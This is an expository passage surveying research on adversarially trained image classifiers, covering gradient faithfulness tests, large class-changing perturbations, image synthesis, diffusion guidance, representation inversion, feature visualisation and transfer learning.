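Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, examined readability and faithfulness separately, using loss gradients for both. To explain why robust networks' gradients are readable, they measured how natural the networks' adversarial examples were. They trained a second network to compress an image into a short list of numbers (128 for CIFAR-10) and then reconstruct it. Since this network learned from natural images, it reconstructs them well and unnatural ones badly. The distance between an image and its reconstruction is thus a rough measure of how far the image lies from the data manifold, the surface in pixel space near which natural images are assumed to lie:

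$$d(x) = \|x - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x))\|_2$$

On MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, adversarial examples for robust networks were closer to the manifold than those for standard networks, and training against a stronger attack brought them closer still. Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training keeps the loss gradient close to the manifold. But they measured the end point of a 40-step attack with a large ℓ2 limit of 12 (pixel values ran from −1 to 1), and the gradient may have changed direction many times along the way. The result is better evidence about large perturbations than about the gradient at the original image, and it doesn't show which pixels the network used.

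One way to test whether a gradient map reflects what the network relies on is to blank out the pixels the map ranks highest and measure how far accuracy falls. However, accuracy may also fall because the network has never seen images full of blanks. Sara Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed blanking out the same share of pixels in every training and test image, then training a new network on the altered training images. If the map ranks pixels well, removing the highest-ranked ones should greatly reduce the new network's accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked ones should have little effect.

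Kim and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and comparing each map with a random ranking. Maps from networks trained against stronger attacks generally did better. The one exception was the plain loss gradient with ℓ2 training, which didn't get better at identifying unimportant pixels.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made the comparison more direct by setting the top of the ranking against the bottom:

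1. Train a standard or robust network, and rank the pixel values of every image by the absolute size of their derivatives, using the logit of the predicted class.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of values in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. Set everything else to zero.
3. Train new networks of the same design on each copy, and measure their accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
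4. Subtract the accuracy obtained with the bottom values from the accuracy obtained with the top values.

A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average. A negative difference means that a new network learns more about the class from the pixels with the smallest derivatives than from those with the largest.

This happened with standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever the copies kept less than about 40% of the values. Simpler standard networks did no better than a random ranking on Fashion MNIST, but passed on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Robust networks had a positive difference on all four datasets at every level below 100%, and training with a larger perturbation limit increased the difference. For one robust network on SVHN, the top 5% of values gave accuracy about 40 points higher than the bottom 5%.

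The pattern held for three other network designs. When the copies kept 20% of the values, the differences for the standard versions were about −5, 2 and 1 points, compared with roughly 15 for versions trained with an ℓ∞ limit of 6/255. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with loss gradients on CIFAR-10 and the ten-class ImageNet, and again the robust networks passed and the standard ones failed. Adding the same function to every logit therefore can't explain the result.

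This is good evidence that a robust network's gradients point to informative pixels, but weaker evidence that the network uses those pixels. Retraining measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, and that network may not use the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues call this the method's main limitation, but cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features. The positions of the blanks can also reveal the class. If a map traces the outline of a horse, keeping only the traced pixels leaves a horse-shaped pattern that a new network could recognise whatever the pixels' values. A map might therefore do well in the test partly because it is readable.

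### Images with a known irrelevant half

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image the network had to use to classify it. Each BlockMNIST image has two 28-by-28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other always contains the same square pattern of lines, which carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

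Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy on test images, and their predictions almost never changed when the irrelevant block was blanked out. Both therefore based their decisions on the digit, so a faithful map should highlight only the digit. The robust networks' gradients did this, but the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient highlights the irrelevant block because the digit appears there in other images, an effect they called feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. Standard networks trained on it had gradients that highlighted only the digit. Leakage did appear with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. It wasn't left over from the random starting weights, because the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated.

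A smaller example shows why adversarial training might prevent leakage. Suppose an "image" is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the rest are all zero. For the image (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), compare two classifiers that both predict the class from the sign of a total:

| | Adds up the first five numbers | First moves each number 0.35 towards zero, stopping at zero, then adds up the first five |
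|---|---|---|
| Total for the original image | 1 | 0.65 |
| Gradient over the first five numbers | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Total after the worst ℓ∞ attack of 0.35 | 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 | 0.30 |
| Prediction under attack | Wrong | Right |

Both classifiers classify every unaltered image correctly. The simple sum responds to all five positions, so an attacker can reverse the decision by making a small change at each one. The other classifier resists the attack by ignoring small values, which also makes its derivative zero wherever there is no signal. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute either function.

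Shah and colleagues trained such networks, with 10,000 hidden units, on this kind of data. Standard training gave equal weight to all five positions, while adversarial training with a limit of 0.35 picked out the one that held the signal. They also proved that if standard training of an infinitely wide network converges, it reaches a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes. One such classifier has a gradient of equal size at every position where the signal could occur, regardless of where it is in a given image. They left open how adversarial training suppresses leakage in deep networks on real photographs.

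The gradient is correct even when it shows leakage. The standard network would respond to small changes in the irrelevant block, just as a good digit classifier should respond to ink in the gap at the top of a 4. But sensitivity to a change doesn't show that the network relies on what is already there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is natural in hindsight, but warn that a user could easily mistake the highlighted pattern of lines for the reason behind the decision.

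The problem also affects explanation methods other than gradients. With standard networks on BlockMNIST, all five of the other methods tested also highlighted both blocks, including occlusion, which covers part of an image and records how the output changes. The same methods showed no leakage with robust networks. This suggests that adversarial training changes how the network responds to the image, rather than just cleaning up the gradient.

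A later test by Srinivas and colleagues supports this. They added an irrelevant letter "A" to MNIST images and put random noise on either the digit or the letter. The standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger in the robust network. In both experiments, however, the irrelevant part was separate from the object and carried no information about the class. Real backgrounds often do carry such information. For example, grass makes a cow more likely. A network may therefore use the grass to recognize the cow, and a map that showed only the cow would not faithfully explain its decision.

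### How strong the training attack should be

Stronger adversarial training generally gives more faithful maps but lowers accuracy. Using the CIFAR-10 networks from their deletion tests, Kim and colleagues found that map quality fell almost steadily as accuracy on unaltered images rose. The exception was again the plain gradient from ℓ2 training, in the test with unimportant pixels. For the same loss of accuracy, maps from networks trained with ℓ2 attacks were better at identifying important pixels, and maps from those trained with ℓ∞ attacks were better at identifying unimportant ones. This fits how their gradients look, which is smooth after ℓ2 training and sparse but patchy after ℓ∞ training.

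Training against stronger attacks improves even the look of the maps only up to a point. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell melanoma from two benign kinds of skin lesion, using 2,400 photographs and ℓ2 limits of up to 9. The standard network's gradients were noisy. As the limit rose, the gradients concentrated on the lesion, and they usually looked clearest at limits between 3 and 5. From about 8, they became very noisy again. Srinivas and colleagues measured a similar decline in very robust networks, along with a sharp fall in accuracy.

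Margeloiu and colleagues judged the maps by eye, so their results concern readability. For one image, the map at a limit of 1 mostly highlighted hairs lying across the skin, while the maps at higher limits highlighted the lesion. The map of the hairs looks wrong, but it could be accurate if the network had learned to use hairs, which a doctor would need to know. Occlusion offers a partial check because it measures how covering part of the image changes the network's output. It located the lesion well in every example for a network with a limit of 4.5, but gave incoherent maps at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

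Some researchers have suggested that each image has its own best perturbation limit, the one that gives the clearest map. But changing the limit means training a different network. If a hospital's network was trained at another limit, a clear map from a network trained at a limit of 4 doesn't explain the hospital network's diagnosis. Choosing the limit by how the map looks would also tend to hide cases in which a network relies on something it shouldn't.

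A more practical suggestion was to retrain only the later layers of a robust network in the standard way. Retraining about half of the network raised accuracy by 3 points and made the maps less noisy, but accuracy was still below that of a fully standard network.

Robust networks' maps can also be unstable. Margeloiu and colleagues trained several networks that differed only in the random order of the training images, and got noticeably different maps. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) altered MNIST images to change the map but not the predicted class, then measured how many of the top quarter of pixels in the original map stayed in the top quarter. The overlap was 58.5% for an adversarially trained network and 57.3% for a standard one, although the adversarially trained network's maps looked much better. Chance alone would give 25%.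 Two nearly identical photographs with the same diagnosis can therefore come with quite different explanations. This doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful, because a network can give the same answer for different reasons.

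## Large perturbations that turn one class into another

An input gradient describes the effect of very small changes to an image. To study larger changes, Tsipras and colleagues used PGD to alter test images so that the loss on their correct labels increased, with limits mostly far above those used in training. Images altered using a standard network looked like the originals with noise added, while those altered using a robust network took on prominent features of another class and could often pass for examples of it.

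### How large the perturbations are

The same ℓ2 limit means different things for images of different sizes. Dividing it by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square change per value, which is easier to compare. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| ℓ2 limit in training | 1.5 | 0.314 | 1 |
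| Root-mean-square change at that limit | 0.054 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| ℓ2 limit for the large perturbations | 4 | 4.7 | 40 |
| Root-mean-square change at that limit | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A Restricted ImageNet image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. A perturbation of length 1 therefore changes a typical value by 1/388, or less than one of the 255 brightness steps. A perturbation of length 40 changes it by about 26 steps, which is easy to see. The limit was the same for the standard and robust networks, so the direction of the change, not its size, explains why one picture looks noisy and the other shows a new animal.

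A tiny perturbation makes a standard network misclassify an image. Further PGD steps increase its confidence in the wrong class, but the changes look like noise to a person. A robust network has learned to ignore many such patterns, so PGD has to change something else in the image to raise the loss.

The training objective doesn't guarantee that this "something else" will be a beak or a wheel. It covers only perturbations up to length 1, so the network's behaviour at length 40 is an extrapolation. Tsipras and colleagues note that training at the larger limit would be impossible, because a perturbation of that size can change what the picture shows and make the original label wrong.

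Researchers first judged such images by eye. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) later tested similar ones on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Participants saw each altered image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine Restricted ImageNet categories. The perturbations had a maximum length of 30, and random noise of that size barely affects people's answers. When the perturbations came from a network trained at an ℓ2 limit of 3, about 90% of answers named a category other than the original. When PGD targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, within the same limit, didn't work either.

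### Evidence against useless gradients

These pictures also help to answer the suspicion that a network seems robust only because its gradients are useless to an attacker. This can happen if, for example, the network first rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels. Most tiny changes then have no effect on the output, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD has no gradient to follow, even if a harmful perturbation lies close by.

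Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called such gradients "obfuscated". They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Their new attacks defeated six completely and the seventh partly.

If raising the perturbation limit doesn't make an attack more successful, that can be a sign that the attack is ineffective. With a large enough limit, an attacker could replace the whole picture with one from another class, so an effective attack should always succeed. Against the network that rounds its input, PGD would fail at any limit.

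PGD can push an image into another class against an adversarially trained network if the perturbation limit is large enough, and doing so meaningfully changes the image. Tsipras and colleagues concluded that the network's robustness is less likely to come from obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues reached the same view of adversarial training because their attacks succeeded some of the time but didn't bring its robust accuracy below the published figures.

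The pictures show that the gradients are useful over long distances, but this is only indirect evidence that PGD finds the worst perturbation within the much smaller training limit. PGD could still miss it. Mądry and colleagues tested this more directly by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points.

### A classifier as an image generator

If PGD can add the features of a class to a photograph, can it also build an image from scratch? Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tried this with adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks that had no special components for making images. Instead of raising the loss of the correct label, they used PGD to lower the loss of a label they chose:

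1. Take all the training images of a class $y$. Compute their mean $\mu_y$ and their covariance $\Sigma_y$, which records how each pair of pixel values varies together.
2. Draw a random image $x_0$, called the seed, from the Gaussian distribution with this mean and covariance.
3. Run PGD from the seed to lower the loss for class $y$, staying within a distance ε of the seed.

In symbols, the generated image is

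$$x = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y), \qquad x_0\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_y,\Sigma_y)$$

A covariance matrix for 150,528 values would have about 22.7 billion entries. Santurkar and colleagues therefore shrank the large images to a quarter of their width and height, which reduced the matrix to about 89 million entries. They then enlarged each seed to full size by repeating its pixels.

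The random seed provides variety, since PGD always produces the same image from the same seed and label. A Gaussian can capture a class's typical colours and broad layout, such as blue at the top and green at the bottom, but the detailed shape of an object has to come from the classifier.

For ImageNet, PGD took 60 steps of length 1 with a limit of 40 on the total perturbation, although the classifier was trained with a limit of only 3. For CIFAR-10, it took 60 steps of length 0.5 with a limit of 30. The CIFAR-10 steps could reach that limit only if they all pointed the same way, so in practice the limit didn't restrict the result.

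The ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, yet it could generate recognisable images of many of the 1,000 classes. Both are possible because ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, and a classifier may have learned the features that terriers share but still confuse one kind of terrier with another.

Earlier researchers also generated images from standard networks, but they had to add constraints to make the results look natural. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) treats the classifier as an implicit model of how probable each image is, and uses this to explain why robust networks can generate images.

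### Repairing, translating and enlarging images

With small changes to the starting image or the objective, the same method can do other jobs. Inpainting fills in a missing part of a picture. Santurkar and colleagues replaced a random 60-by-60 patch of a photograph with its average colour, then minimised

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\,\|(x-x')\odot(1-m)\|_2$$

Here $x$ is the damaged photograph, and $m$ is a mask that is 1 in the missing patch and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication value by value, so the second term penalises changes outside the patch, and a larger λ penalises them more. The method needs the correct label, but the classifier can usually predict it from the damaged photograph. Some failures were plausible pictures that differed from the original, while others were plainly wrong.

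Image translation turns a picture of one category into a picture of another, for example a horse into a zebra. PGD starts from a real photograph and changes it to lower the classifier's loss for the other category. Santurkar and colleagues trained separate robust classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras, apples from oranges and summer from winter scenes. The method doesn't need matching pairs, such as photographs of a horse and a zebra in the same pose, because a classifier can learn from separate collections of each.

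Super-resolution produces a larger, sharper version of a small image. PGD starts from a crude enlargement, made by repeating pixels, and adjusts it to lower the loss for the correct class while staying close to the starting image. Santurkar and colleagues tested this on Restricted ImageNet images shrunk eightfold. Measured against the originals, the results had a root-mean-square error of about 0.084, compared with 0.086 for bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images smoothly. The PGD results looked much sharper, but the small reduction in error suggests that much of the added detail was plausible rather than correct.

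Translation also exposed a classifier that had learned to use the wrong feature. Most of the examples came from networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, but when Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse–zebra classifier against ℓ∞ attacks, it seemed to associate horses with blue sky. Turning a zebra into a horse changed the background rather than the animal. A blue sky covers many pixels, so a small perturbation can't easily remove it. Adversarial training therefore gives a network no reason to ignore the sky if it predicts the label.

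Large perturbations can therefore reveal an unwanted shortcut, as long as the viewer doesn't assume that a robust network always relies on the object. Santurkar and colleagues suggest training on a more varied dataset, since a classifier that must distinguish many classes can't rely on the background as easily. They also note that other image-translation methods sometimes change the background by mistake.

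### Two scores that disagree

Santurkar and colleagues compared their generator with two generative adversarial networks (GANs), BigGAN and the older WGAN-GP. A GAN trains one network to make images and another to tell them from real ones. The comparison used the Inception Score, for which higher is better:

| Inception Score | Real training images | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
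| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier beat BigGAN, then the leading generator, on one measure. But it did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4.

Both measures use the Inception network, a standard ImageNet classifier. For the Inception Score, this network predicts class probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ for every generated image, and the average of these predictions is $p(y)$. The score is

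$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction for one image differs from the average. The score is high if the network is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. With 1,000 classes, it runs from 1, when every image gets the same prediction, to 1,000, when every prediction is certain and all classes are equally common. If the network were always split evenly between two classes, with all classes still equally common overall, the score would be 500.

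FID compares generated images with real ones. It takes the Inception network's internal activations for both sets and computes their means, $\mu_G$ and $\mu_R$, and their covariances, $\Sigma_G$ and $\Sigma_R$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_R-\mu_G\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_G-2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_G)^{1/2}\big)$$

The result is zero if the means and covariances match.

Santurkar and colleagues explain the disagreement by pointing out that their images are essentially adversarial examples. PGD made them by increasing one classifier's confidence in a chosen class, and adversarial examples often affect other classifiers too. The Inception network may therefore be more confident than the visible content justifies, which would raise the Inception Score. A GAN learns to make its images hard to distinguish from real ones, which is closer to what FID measures.

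*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) shows that the score can be misleading. Barratt and Sharma started from random noise and followed the Inception network's gradients toward each class in turn. The resulting images scored 986 out of a possible 1,000. When they started from a GAN's images instead, the score reached 900, although the images looked no more natural than before. The score also ignores variety within a class, so a generator that made only one convincing image per class could score 1,000.

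A deliberate attack can also produce a misleading FID. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) optimised noise images to match the Inception activations of real ImageNet photographs. The images got an FID of 1.05, though nobody would prefer them to BigGAN's. Alfarra and colleagues found that FID was harder to manipulate when they replaced the Inception network with an adversarially trained version. But Santurkar and colleagues hadn't optimised against the Inception network, so their poor FID is still good evidence that their images differed from real ones in important ways.

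The CIFAR-10 scores are harder to interpret because the Inception network was trained to predict ImageNet's classes rather than CIFAR-10's. Barratt and Sharma found "moving van" and "milk can" among its most common predictions for real CIFAR-10 images.

### Robust classifiers as guides

Later researchers mostly used robust classifiers to help other generators rather than to make images on their own. *MAGIC* (Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) edited single photographs by combining a classifier's gradients with several other constraints, including a mask showing where the object should go. The classifier was trained on perturbations with an ℓ2 limit of only 0.05, compared with 3 for Santurkar's ImageNet network. The researchers found that a more robust classifier tended to lose fine edges and details, and that its lower accuracy could steer the edit towards the wrong class.

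A diffusion model makes an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. To steer the process towards a class $y$, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol proposed adding a classifier's gradient at each step. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \nabla_x \log p(y\mid x)$$

The first term on the right is the score, which the diffusion model estimates, and the second comes from the classifier. Multiplying the second term by a number greater than 1 makes the images fit the class more closely but reduces their variety.

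In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) argued that a standard classifier is a poor guide for diffusion models, partly by citing Srinivas and Fleuret's proof about adding the same function to every logit. Adding this function doesn't change the log-probability gradient that guidance uses. Their concern is still reasonable, because tiny, rapid variations in the classifier's output could spoil that gradient.

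An existing robust classifier wouldn't work as a guide, since it has learned from clean images and most steps of the process involve noisy ones. Kawar and colleagues therefore trained a new one. They added a random amount of noise to each ImageNet image, then attacked it with up to seven PGD steps within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The attack stopped as soon as the classifier made a mistake, because a full attack on an already noisy image could overwhelm the network early in training. They used the classifier to guide a diffusion model that already received the class label:

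| | No classifier | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. Most of the improvement in FID came from using a classifier at all, and making it robust improved FID by only another 0.12. A gain that small might not mean better pictures. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) showed that matching generated images to real ones in their mix of predicted ImageNet classes can lower FID substantially without improving quality. Stronger guidance would also produce the higher precision and lower recall, and Kawar and colleagues gave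 the robust classifier's gradient twice the weight of the standard one's because they found that each worked best at its own setting.

Their survey is better evidence. People compared 200 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made from the same random noise and label, but one was guided by a robust classifier and the other by a standard one. Among people who expressed a preference, the majority favoured the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the standard classifier's in 31.5%. The margin was smaller across all 5,018 individual answers, with 40.4% for the robust classifier, 32.4% for the standard one and the rest undecided.

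Classifiers can also guide diffusion models without adversarial training. *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) adapts guidance to classifiers that were not trained on noisy images by stabilizing their gradients. Classifier-free guidance needs no classifier, because it combines a diffusion model's predictions with and without the class label.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) used a robust classifier to correct the images a flow model generates. A flow model turns noise into an image by following a learned velocity at each point, and small errors in the velocity lead to imperfect images. Running the model backwards from real images gives paths that should lead back to those images when followed forwards. Bojan and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish points on these backward paths from points on the ordinary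 forward ones, which requires no object labels such as "dog" or "truck". The classifier's gradient then nudges each image towards the backward paths as the model generates it.

On CIFAR-10, one correction lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. One correction increased network evaluations from 40 to 42, whereas the uncorrected model needed about 134 to reach a similar FID of 3.58. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable and extra corrections didn't help consistently. But a network that estimated the score directly did slightly better, with an FID of 3.45 after one correction and 3.37 after eleven. Bojan and colleagues used only that network in their larger experiments on ImageNet.

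## Internal features that can be inverted, visualised and reused

The last layer of an image classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, plus a constant. Those activations are the network's representation of the image, written $R(x)$. A ResNet-50 reduces an image of 150,528 values to a representation of 2,048 numbers, or coordinates. Ideally, each coordinate would measure something a person could name, such as fur or wheels, and images with similar representations would show similar things. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that standard networks fall far short of this ideal and that adversarially trained ones come much closer.

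### Unrelated images with the same representation

Engstrom and colleagues picked two unrelated images, a source $x_1$ and a target $x_2$, and looked for a change to the source that would give it the target's representation:

$$x_1' = x_1 + \arg\min_{\delta} \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

With a standard network, it is easy to alter an image so that its representation nearly matches that of a different image, while it still looks almost exactly like the original. A picture that anyone would call a dog can therefore have nearly the same representation as a picture of a fish.

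This is a more serious defect than a wrong label because all 2,048 coordinates of the two images' representations nearly match, while an ordinary adversarial example only has to change which logit is largest. Any classifier that uses this representation, including one trained later for a different task, could hardly distinguish the two images.

Some overlap is unavoidable, because a network that reduces 150,528 values to 2,048 has to give many images nearly the same representation. What matters is whether those images look alike to a person. The search above can test this, since it amounts to recovering an image from its representation, a technique known as representation inversion:

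1. Compute the target's representation and keep it fixed.
2. Start from a different photograph or from random noise.
3. Take a step of length 1 in pixel space, in the direction that most reduces the distance between the current image's representation and the target's.
4. Repeat until there have been 10,000 steps.

The objective does not reward natural-looking images. Engstrom and colleagues capped the ℓ2 norm of the total change at 1,000, but the cap had no effect because two images of this size with values from 0 to 1 can be at most 388 apart.

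### What changes in a robust network

The main experiments used ResNet-50 networks trained on Restricted ImageNet. The robust network, trained with an ℓ2 limit of 3, had a clean accuracy of 92.39%, compared with 98.01% for the standard one. When Engstrom and colleagues inverted the robust network's representations, the results resembled the target whatever image the search started from. They showed the same kind of object with similar visible features, but weren't exact copies. Inverting a blend of two representations gave plausible intermediate images.

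The method also worked for photographs from ImageNet classes that Restricted ImageNet leaves out, and for structured random patterns that show no object. The network had learned to distinguish only nine broad groups of animals, so its representation kept much more information about an image than that task required.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the source, and measured how close it came to the target:

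$$\frac{\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2}$$

In the standard network, a small change to the source brought this ratio close to zero. In the robust network, the ratio stayed high until the permitted change was much larger than the training limit of 3. Even when the permitted change was too small for a good match, some of the target's features appeared in the picture.

Adversarial training doesn't directly require any of this, just as it doesn't directly require large perturbations to turn one class into another. It constrains the loss rather than the representation, and only for perturbations within the training limit. A network could therefore satisfy the objective even if adding a noise-like pattern of length 10 or 20 to an image of a dog gave it the representation of a fish.

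The distance measurements alone can't rule out that a robust network simply responds more weakly to every pattern. If it responded ten times more weakly, an attacker would need a perturbation ten times as large, but the perturbation would still look like noise. The pictures are better evidence, because the large changes make the input look like the target. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that robust networks share invariances with human vision, and Engstrom and colleagues explain the pictures by extending that conjecture to the network's internal features. The inversions are consistent with this explanation but don't test it against others.

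### Recovering images with a trained decoder

Standard networks' representations retain much of the picture, even though inverting them fails. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) describes a decoder network trained to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's logits. The decoder recovered a surprising amount about the objects in a scene and their arrangement, even though logits are computed from the representation and usually contain fewer numbers.

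A decoder succeeds because it has learned from real photographs and so tends to produce something that looks like one. Gradient descent on the pixels lacks this bias and stops at the first match it finds. The main problem with a standard representation is therefore the large number of unnatural images that share it, rather than a lack of information.

Robust networks are easier to invert even with a decoder. The same study got better reconstructions from robust logits, and a decoder trained on them with ImageNet could reconstruct images from other datasets without retraining. Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, deliberately used simple decoders, each a mirror image of the classifier it inverted. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values from 0 to 1 is

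$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

For VGG-16, an older and simpler design than ResNet, PSNR rose from 18.35 decibels with the standard network to 21.06 with the robust one, a squared error about 46% lower. The robust network was the worse classifier, with a clean accuracy of 48.7% against 65.0%. Results were similar for AlexNet, a smaller network, except that the standard version did slightly better on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity, when the decoder's training also rewarded realistic-looking output. Decoding was easier here than inverting $R(x)$ because the decoders worked from earlier layers. The VGG-16 layer has 100,352 values, about two-thirds as many as the image itself.

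### Visualising one coordinate at a time

Inversion uses the whole representation. To find out what a single coordinate responds to, researchers search for an image that makes it as large as possible:

$$x' = x_0 + \arg\max_{\delta}\, R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

Feature visualisation changes an image to increase one coordinate of a network's representation. Engstrom and colleagues did this in 200 steps of length 1 from various starting images $x_0$, including noise. In a standard network, the coordinate rises easily, but the image usually stays close to $x_0$ or fills with patterns that mean nothing to a person.

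Earlier researchers dealt with this by adding a prior, or an assumption about what images should look like. Some shifted and rotated the image at random during the search, so only patterns that survived these changes could build up. Others smoothed the gradients, or allowed only images that a separate generator could produce. The pictures improved, but it became hard to tell what came from the network and what from the prior. If a generator trained on photographs draws a convincing bird's head, the network may have responded only to a curved edge, and the generator may have added the rest. Even using priors, Chris Olah and colleagues found that the coordinates of one standard network's representation didn't seem to correspond to meaningful ideas.

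Visualising the features of a robust network requires no prior. Engstrom and colleagues maximised coordinates directly and got recognisable features, and a given coordinate produced the same feature from different starting images. They also found the same feature in the test photographs that activated that coordinate most strongly. This second check is important because a visualisation is an extreme image, and the coordinate could respond to something different in ordinary photographs.

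*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a test of how well people could work out what activates a unit in a network. Visualisations from a robust ResNet-50 helped significantly more than those from a standard ResNet-50, and more than those from every other network tested except GoogLeNet. But for all the networks, including the robust one, real photographs that strongly activated the unit helped far more than visualisations.

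Visualisations from robust networks also remain easy to distinguish from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports that a detector trained to tell the two apart using a standard network was right 99.19% of the time when applied to an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Such a detector makes it possible to build a network that processes photographs normally but produces misleading visualisations. The paper describes a robust network altered in this way so that the visualisations of different units look nearly identical. This takes deliberate tampering, so it doesn't discredit the visualisations of an unaltered network, but it does show that a unit's visualisation need not reveal how the unit responds to real photographs.

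Methods that rely on priors have improved. *VITAL* (2025) searches for images whose internal activations are distributed like those of real images. In a study with 58 participants, people described its pictures of individual neurons more accurately than those of MACO, previously the best such method. Someone who only wants a readable picture therefore needs a robust network less than in 2019, but it is still difficult to separate the network's contribution from the prior's.

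### Adding stripes to a photograph

If the search starts from a photograph and stops early, it adds a feature and leaves the rest of the picture largely intact. Engstrom and colleagues call this feature manipulation. They gave some coordinates names, such as "stripes" and "red limbs", based on their visualisations, and added these features to randomly chosen photographs.

They stopped the search as soon as the chosen coordinate became larger than every other coordinate of the representation. Suppose "stripes" starts at 0.2 and the largest coordinate is 1.5. The search raises "stripes" until it exceeds whichever coordinate is then the largest, which may no longer be at 1.5 because changing the image affects the other coordinates too. This rule is only a heuristic, because coordinates may have different typical ranges, and one that is usually small needs a bigger change to the image before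 it becomes the largest.

### Reusing the features for other tasks

Representations are also useful for tasks the network was never trained on. In transfer learning, developers take a network trained on a large dataset and adapt it to a task with less data. The method that takes the least compute is to keep all the weights fixed and train only a new final layer on $R(x)$. Fine-tuning instead starts from the old weights and trains the whole network on the new task.

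Robust networks often transfer to new datasets better than standard ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. This is unusual because standard networks that are more accurate on ImageNet generally transfer better. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds on 12 datasets, using four sizes of ResNet and nine ℓ2 limits between 0.01 and 5. With fixed weights, the best robust network matched or beat the best standard one on every dataset. It reached 95.50% on CIFAR-10 against 81.29%, and 81.16% on CIFAR-100 against 60.08%. Fine-tuning narrowed the gaps, with scores of 98.70% against 97.72% on CIFAR-10 and 89.22% against 86.20% on CIFAR-100. On four datasets (aircraft, cars, flowers and pets), the fine-tuned networks were within 0.2 points of each other. Robust networks also made better starting points for systems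 that locate objects in photographs.

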